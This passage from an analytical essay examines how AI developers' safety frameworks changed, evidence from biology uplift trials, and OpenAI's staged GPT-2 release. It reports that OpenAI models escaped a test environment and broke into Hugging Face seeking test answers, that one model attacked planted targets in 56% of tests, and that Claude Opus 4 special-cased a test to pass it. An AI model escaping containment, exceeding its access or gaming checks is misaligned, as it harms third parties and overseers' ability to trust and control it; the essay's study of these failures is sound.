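Anthropic has tightened its practice in a similar way. Mathur reports that the company delayed training its next model after raising the security and safety standards it must meet before training begins. Its published policy did not require the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

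### New dangers in the frameworks

The frameworks now cover dangers that the first versions omitted or barely mentioned. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The current policy covers only chemical and biological weapons. It describes a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create a novel weapon. Such a team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", but it is unclear from that phrase whether the new threshold is higher or lower.

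OpenAI's first framework treated persuasion as one of four main risks. In 2025, OpenAI moved it to other policies, including its rules against political campaigning. The new framework gave priority to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society would have to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but argued that it could not cope with a model at the old Critical level. He thought a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes this harder, because people often can't measure a new danger until it is close.

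Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match the legal requirements of California and the European Union. It lists both harmful manipulation and loss of control among its subjects. Regulation seems to have led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation again after dropping it from its voluntary framework.

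OpenAI's 2025 revision also gave more weight to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Stein-Perlman found only one sentence on it in the 2023 framework. The new one covered what a misaligned model might do inside the company, but only cyber capabilities clearly triggered the safeguards. He also doubted that the suggested tests would work, because a model that rarely misbehaves might never do so during testing.

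A new threshold restricts a company little when its current models are far below it. Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes, for example, restricted nothing on the day it took effect. Such additions are real improvements, but a company can make them without giving anything up, so they are weak evidence that it is willing to tighten its framework when that requires a sacrifice.

### Clauses about rivals

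Of the three companies, only Anthropic included an escape clause in its first framework, which was meant for extreme emergencies. By February 2026, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. The stated reason is that society gains little if one company safeguards a dangerous ability while others do not.

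OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Stein-Perlman welcomed these conditions, though he didn't trust OpenAI to meet the last one.

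Anthropic can now go ahead even if no rival has released anything. If it concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies proceeding partly on the grounds that its own models add little to it, its Risk Reports must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

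These clauses address a real problem, since withholding a dangerous ability achieves less once anyone can get it elsewhere. But when several companies base their safeguards on one another's, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, because the next company may measure its own safeguards against OpenAI's new, lower level.

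Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards goes in the opposite direction. It applies only where Anthropic could match them at a similar or lower cost, and the company will not necessarily delay anything to keep the promise.

### Whether the pattern supports the critics

Outside assessments have been mixed. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's version 3.0 at first but came to value its Risk Reports and public goals, although the company still sets the goals and judges its own progress. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's 2025 framework was better organised than the first, but too vague to constrain the company. He called its provision for outside evaluation weaker than the earlier promise of independent audits but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored that promise.

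Others have been harsher. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which included the abandoned commitment to slow or stop. Calvin also objected that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei responded to the list by citing costly steps the company had taken, such as strictly filtering biological content and delaying the release of its Mythos model. In July 2026, the panel of the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI developers, made the charge of "moving the goalposts".

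That phrase fits some of the changes well. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements days before relying on them, and dropped a research threshold just as it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. The phrase fits OpenAI's conduct since August 2026 badly, and if Anthropic was right about the danger, it doesn't describe the decision to treat self-replication as a checkpoint.

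Each company made one change to what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and all three changes weakened the consequence. Most of the changes that made the frameworks stricter added new reports or thresholds that models are far from reaching. Developers have therefore tended to loosen the requirements most likely to stop them and tighten less burdensome ones, with OpenAI's recent safeguards as the main exception.

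Developers did not justify any of the twelve loosenings by observing that models were less dangerous than feared. They based two on arguments about danger, and most of the others on concerns about rivals, the burden of testing or the difficulty of writing good rules. The idea that a cautious threshold rises as uncertainty falls can't explain these loosenings, because the developers rarely claimed to have become more certain. The only change in the table based on an observed danger made the safeguards stricter.

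The critics are therefore right that the revisions loosen the frameworks on balance, and that evidence about danger doesn't explain this. The evidence of bad faith is weaker. A company that honestly reviewed whatever obstructed its work would make similar revisions, and the three companies compete with and copy one another, so their clauses about rivals are not independent decisions. Still, when a company drops a requirement for reasons unrelated to the risk, its honesty doesn't make the public any safer.

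## What evidence since 2023 says about where the thresholds belong

The developers seldom cited evidence about danger when they loosened their frameworks, but a revision can be right even if the stated reason for it is poor. Evidence that models reaching the first thresholds gave attackers little help would suggest that the thresholds were too strict, and evidence that models below them caused harm would suggest that they were too lax. Researchers now have some evidence of both kinds, mostly about biology and cybersecurity, and it supports different conclusions in the two fields.

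### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

A model reaches Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make a weapon of mass destruction and use it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below this threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next leading model whether or not the model needed them, partly to practice running the safeguards.

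That model was Claude Opus 4. In the system card, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic divides its evaluations into two kinds. If a model does badly on a "rule-out" evaluation, the company concludes that the model is below the threshold. A "rule-in" evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations.

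The most direct evidence came from a small planning trial. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, each with a stated range of plus or minus 13 points, and Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk.

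Opus 4 was therefore on the safe side of the lower cut-off, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 because the result was too close to it. A rough calculation supports that decision. Taking the two averages at opposite ends of their ranges gives an uplift as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Both cut-offs fall between those values, so a trial of this size could hardly have shown which side of either one the model was on.

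The upper cut-off was also out of reach, because if people with only the internet score 25%, even a perfect plan gives an uplift of just 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was out of reach too if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. With a control group this good, the trial could reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt, but it couldn't show that the model was dangerous.

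The other results were mixed. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks, on which a score below 50% would rule the danger out and a score above 80% would rule it in. The model scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

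Anthropic also admitted that it didn't know how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world. The experts it surveyed agreed that hands-on skill matters, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier. The company said it was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might return the model to ASL-2. Karnofsky reported that more than nine months later, it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. More written plans would not have resolved this, because the open question was what people could do in a laboratory.

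### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best public evidence on that question appeared six days before Karnofsky's post. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy.

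The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with them. The second group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is about one person and is not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but again not significantly. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

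Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

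The researchers also found that people with models got further before failing. A larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. This fits the idea that models help beginners get started, which could matter a good deal to someone with more than eight weeks.

Participants' accounts suggest why the models didn't help more. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

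### What the trial implies for ASL-3

Claude Opus 4 was available throughout the trial, so the results bear on the model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. The participants also resembled the people the ASL-3 threshold describes. Most were undergraduates, and half of them came from biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields. Taken at face value, the results suggest that Anthropic activated ASL-3 earlier than it had to, because Opus 4 and competing models gave such people modest help at most.

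The trial was too small to establish this firmly. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, and a 73% chance if models had tripled the odds. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take roughly 630 participants, about four times as many as they had.

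Small gains could also compound over a long project. If a weapon took five independent steps and a model made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 1.42⁵, or about 5.8, times as likely to succeed, which would exceed Anthropic's upper cut-off. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks, slightly less than for a typical single task. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, so the trial can't show how gains combine in practice.

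The study is even weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task on which the participants' models had performed poorly. People are also getting better at using these tools, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the study, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time it was published.

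The trial also did not include skilled attackers. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better question, whereas a beginner may follow bad advice for weeks. Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-funded teams, and in May 2025 it judged that Opus 4 was far below that threshold. It based this judgement on computer-based tests and on red-teaming, in which experts probed the model for help with designing weapons. A null result for beginners is no reason to relax the threshold for professionals, who may gain more from the same model.

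### The Hugging Face breach

The most important evidence in cybersecurity came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

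Several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI disagreed about at least one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it still placed at High in its statement of 7 August.

The experts had a reasonable case, since the July attack looks much like the novel attacks on hardened targets in OpenAI's definition of Critical. But the definition doesn't specify how well defended a hardened target has to be or how often the model must succeed, so two people could agree on every fact about the breach and still rate the models differently.

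The breach is better evidence about when safeguards should begin. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for High models before deployment, but only Critical models need them during development. OpenAI was testing the models internally when they escaped. It later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards and did not apply them because its framework required them too late.

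This is the strongest evidence since 2023 that one of the first thresholds was too lax, and it partly vindicates the early critics who thought OpenAI had set its upper levels too high. The breach of one company's systems was far from the catastrophes the framework exists to prevent. But the containment failed for reasons unrelated to the victim, so a model with a more harmful goal or a more sensitive target could have used the same gap.

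OpenAI announced in August that it now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. Models rated High therefore trigger protections during development that the written framework reserved for models rated Critical.

### Why OpenAI was surprised

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do, Constantin reported. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* quotes a blog post by Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models, too, had breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reported.

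A developer can make this mistake in two ways. It may fail to notice that a model has an ability, or it may know about the ability but fail to foresee that the model will use it without permission. OpenAI seems to have done both. Pachocki and Brockman described the first kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the second. During limited internal use, a model trained for very long tasks misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

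OpenAI responded to the breach in a similar way. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and planted targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests. Astra, a stronger model OpenAI was then preparing to release, never did. Misbehavior as frequent as Sol's is easy to catch, so OpenAI could probably have had this warning before July if anyone had thought to design the test.

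The result for Astra is encouraging, but the test was modelled on a known failure, so the result gives less assurance about failures nobody has seen yet.

### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI's first statement about it, on 7 August, rested on a few days of internal testing and the opinions of experts. By 1 September the company had three main pieces of evidence:

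- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text in doing so. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
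- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined them into working attacks, one of which took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

The first result would have limited value even without the worry about training, because a perfect score shows only that a model is at least as good as the test can measure. The expert assessments are the most convincing, because a working attack on real software is close to the harm itself. Anthropic's planning trial graded essays, and linking those grades to a weapon required many assumptions.

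OpenAI's published grounds for the decision are its own tests, although it had promised in August to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model too. The evidence also falls slightly short of the threshold's wording. Under one of its two conditions, a model reaches Critical if it can attack "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system. The finding is more credible because it was the less convenient one for OpenAI.

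The 2023 version of that condition covered all software and was untestable. OpenAI had since tightened the framework by lowering the condition, so a model now reaches Critical sooner. The Astra decision shows that this change mattered, although a company could have reached the same verdict under the other condition, which covers novel attacks.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared one Critical in September. Seven months is little time to design and install the safeguards for the next level, and OpenAI had to pause some of its training to catch up when it reached Critical. A threshold has to be far enough below the danger to leave time for that work.

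### Why measures of automated AI research disagree

Automated AI research is harder to judge because Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, which nobody can observe by testing a single model. This may explain how the company could declare the threshold met in November 2026 while placing its latest model below it.

Even accurate measures of the same system can give very different impressions. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a research project ten times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If people must also check the AI's work, and checking takes a quarter of the project's original time, the total rises to 0.53 and the project goes only about 1.9 times as fast.

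A company could truthfully report either that AI does 80% of the work or that its projects go just under twice as fast. Its overall progress might speed up even less if its experiments had to wait for computing power. The company would therefore seem far past a threshold based on the share of work AI does, but might seem hardly changed if the threshold were based on overall progress.

Some measures are also inaccurate. Developers often judge programming ability by whether a model's code passes automatic tests, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes passed them by cheating. In one case that Anthropic published, the model had to improve how a piece of software handles version numbers. It decided that one of the tests was wrong, then wrote code that detects when that test is running and gives the expected answer. A scorer that only counts passes would record this as a success.

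Controlled trials partly address this problem because they measure what people accomplish with a model. Hong and colleagues note that such trials, including some in software development, have often produced results one wouldn't expect from benchmarks. But a trial of programmers wouldn't measure the pace of research at a company where models work alone for long periods.

This evidence does not yet show whether the first thresholds for AI research were too strict. Anthropic dropped the lower of its two levels when it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The difficulty of measuring progress neither justifies that change nor shows that the level was in the right place.

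### Which way forecasters have erred

Thresholds depend on predictions about what models will enable people to do. If experts had consistently overestimated the danger, developers would have some reason to raise the thresholds even without a decisive test.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey alongside the laboratory trial, asking 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median forecasts of the virologists, the superforecasters and the whole sample for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks, along with the rates the trial's designers had assumed. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the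 virologists and the superforecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. Virologists were the furthest off, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one trial.

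Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Experts have therefore underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer hard biology questions, while overestimating how much those answers would help a beginner in the lab.

This matters because experts have treated benchmark scores as signs of danger. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Hong and colleagues say leading models already outperform experts on such benchmarks. A developer would tighten its framework if it relied on benchmarks but might loosen it if it relied on the trial.

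Parry and colleagues went back to 65 of their forecasters with the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result was surprising, but this small change was sensible because the trial covered models that were already ageing.

Their forecasts also became more alike, possibly because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions by then. People who see what others think often move closer together without learning anything about the world. The earlier calculation of safety margins showed that a cautious threshold should rise when uncertainty falls, but this agreement may not reflect lower uncertainty, so it may not support raising a threshold.

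OpenAI's predictions for cybersecurity were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Since predictions in another field were too high, the record doesn't support a general claim that the first frameworks were too cautious.

### What the evaluations can justify

Evaluations improved greatly but unevenly between 2023 and 2026. In cybersecurity, they can now show that a model is dangerous, because testers can watch it break into well-defended software. These evaluations and the July breach are together enough to justify requiring safeguards earlier in development.

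Test results are much weaker grounds for raising a threshold than for lowering one, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. In July, OpenAI's models did things that its safety staff had not expected, so a developer that now proposed to raise a threshold because its models had failed a set of tests would need those tests to be unusually thorough.

In biology, the laboratory trial supports a narrower change. It gives developers reason to stop treating a high score on written questions as a sign that beginners are close to making a weapon. They could change their tests and keep the threshold, which already concerns significant help to people with basic training. But if they dropped the old tests before anyone had a quick test that predicts success in a laboratory, they would have very little evidence for judging a model. Anthropic observed in 2025 that determining a model's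 status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, which is when the company most needs an answer.

Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI wants to be "extremely confident" that it understands the range of its next models' capabilities and can measure them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No developer has shown that it can meet this standard for biology or AI research.

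Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be a practical step. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat in 2026 would find, and the median forecast was that 7% of the people with models would finish the core tasks. The forecasters also said in advance how a much worse result would change their estimates of risk. If 25% succeeded with models and only 5% without, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

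## Two cases of early caution later relaxed: GPT-2 and recombinant DNA

In February 2019, almost five years before it published a safety framework, OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on safety grounds. It then released the model in steps over the next nine months. Biologists had similarly restricted gene splicing in the 1970s and later relaxed the rules. Neither case led to the disaster people feared, so both seem to support developers who say that early caution should give way to experience, though how much depends on what people learned before they relaxed the restrictions.

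### What OpenAI feared in 2019

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, but it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. On subjects well covered in its training data, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* listed four malicious uses that the company could imagine: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

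OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It didn't claim to have shown that the model was dangerous, and its announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember it using. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

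Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among the seven people who signed the announcement.

### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing a model in steps and watching for harm in between. Its early posts slightly understated the parameter counts of the smaller versions, and it later corrected them.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the risk |
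|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Much smaller than the model that worried it |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Little more convincing than the previous version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with researchers before publishing them. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text. OpenAI publicly released about 250,000 samples of text from each version and setting, including the full model, so that outsiders could work on detection without having the model.

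The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would. In August, OpenAI announced the release of a larger version of GPT-2 and wrote in the same post that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

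By November, Cornell researchers had scored three versions of GPT-2 for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI argued that the small gain in the last step made it more inclined to publish the full model. The previous step had added 0.65 points, more than three times as much. Comparing each model only with the one before is reasonable for a single step, but a developer that keeps accepting slightly more dangerous models could eventually release a very dangerous one, unless it also limits the total increase in danger.

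### Detection and the search for misuse

OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and released it with the model. But in August the company had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about 9% would be.

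OpenAI therefore relaxed its restrictions without solving the detection problem. The Middlebury researchers had also shown that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. Neither fact suggests that the early worries were mistaken.

The reassuring evidence came mainly from a search for actual misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored public forums for people planning to abuse GPT-2. The company saw some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, no instructions and no case of anyone using the model for either. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

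The value of such a search depends on how likely it was to find misuse if there was any. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20% chance that people were seriously misusing the smaller versions. If the search had a 90% chance of finding this, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 2%. If it had a 30% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. For skilled attackers, OpenAI's chance was probably closer to 30% than 90%, because they don't usually discuss their plans in public and its detector missed one machine-written text in twenty. For most of the period, the search also couldn't reveal misuse of the full model, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had it.

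### Replications and objections

Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling soon trained a model of the same size. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that this cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted other researchers' code for Grover, a similar model built to study fake news, and collected their own web pages because OpenAI had not released its data. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

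The students published their model shortly after OpenAI's August release. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They said they had repeatedly tried and failed to contact OpenAI's researchers. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023), people were still downloading the students' substitute dataset almost 500,000 times a month.

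Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a version of GPT-2 but decided not to release it. He explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy could save someone much of the computing needed to train a better one. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. Some developers therefore followed OpenAI's cautious example, while others published in reaction to it.

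Critics had objected from the beginning. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as biological weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He thought society could protect itself against deception by making the technology well known, because people who know about Photoshop don't trust every photograph. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse, noting that in OpenAI's showcase story, a unicorn named for its single horn has four. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

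Zhang's argument works better for fake photographs than for spam, because a spammer needs to fool only a few people and gains when messages cost less to write. The argument also supports less tolerance for the dangers that safety frameworks now cover. Knowing that a virus exists does not protect anyone from infection, and Zhang himself said that society should restrict access to destructive technologies that are sufficiently dangerous.

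EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of risks without anything close to a rigorous assessment of them. The company had let a few journalists try the full model but refused academics access. EFF also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. It argued that no company could fix people's willingness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. Within three months, OpenAI answered part of this complaint by recruiting research partners and publishing the samples.

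Other early responses were less certain. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, gave reasons for releasing the model, but its author was undecided about whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

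### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark (2024), then at Anthropic, reviewed the GPT-2 episode in *Import AI 375*. He reports that every misuse OpenAI listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He thinks the effects had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use of language models was probably the mass production of poor-quality text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

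Clark gives two reasons for the error. First, OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had its skills and resources. Abuse became common only when simple interfaces let people without such skills use the technology. Second, OpenAI had done too few experiments. Clark considers its comparison of synthetic and real news useful, but OpenAI had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

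Forecasters later made a similar mistake about the laboratory trial in biology, when they overestimated how much models would help beginners.

Clark believes the slow release increased the number of copies, because researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The subtitle of the Brown post, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, fits that explanation. But large language models were improving quickly and many groups wanted one, so they would probably have built similar models anyway. NVIDIA trained one with 8.3 billion parameters that summer.

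He also doubts that anyone could have controlled the technology for long. By his rough estimate, a model that cost $100,000 to train in 2019 cost $500 to train in 2024. If the cost fell steadily, it halved about every eight months, so it more than halved during the nine months of OpenAI's staged release. Withholding a model can delay copies by less capable groups, but the delay gets shorter as training gets cheaper.

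This made Clark wary of licences for AI developers, worldwide pauses and other strict rules based on a confident picture of future risk, partly because governments rarely give up powers. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he co-founded a company that such rules would restrict. His admission that OpenAI misjudged the timing is more credible, because it reflects badly on his own work. He doesn't dismiss the risks, and he allows that strong regulation may be necessary if AI keeps improving as he expects.

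### Overcaution or cheap insurance

People buy fire insurance without regretting it when their house doesn't burn down, so the lack of a disaster can't by itself show that OpenAI was too cautious. A delay is worth its cost if the cost is smaller than

(chance of harm) × (size of the harm) × (share of the harm that the delay prevents).

Suppose the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay and has a 5% chance of happening. The delay is then worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the expected harm. OpenAI's critics mostly disputed the chance of harm, but OpenAI's case was weaker on how much harm the delay would prevent. The company released the full model after nine months, without an adequate detector, when the world was hardly better prepared. By then other groups had copied the model, and some had published larger ones.

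The full model's record after release is better evidence than the search for misuse. Anyone could download the model from November 2019, and Clark's account mentions no serious harm from it. Little had changed in the previous nine months, so releasing it in February would probably have been safe too. OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-2, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

The delay also did little harm. For some months, researchers had to make do with smaller versions, samples or copies, and a few groups spent money repeating OpenAI's work. EFF feared that the delay would damage AI's habit of open publication. That could be a much greater harm, but companies later had strong commercial reasons to keep their models secret, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's example contributed to the secrecy.

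The staged release let OpenAI test a way of releasing models while mistakes would still do little harm. By November, the company said it was continuing mainly to give others an example of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that some people praised OpenAI for starting a discussion, while others thought the replications had made its secrecy pointless. Both groups were right, because the restrictions gave little protection but the exercise was useful practice.

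OpenAI's partners kept the full GPT-2 private for months, but later developers couldn't count on the same orderly process. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

Developers restricted models again in 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and gave GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, and Anthropic delayed its Mythos model. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 at first, and that nothing terrible followed its release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) was already sceptical in tone on the day the full model came out.

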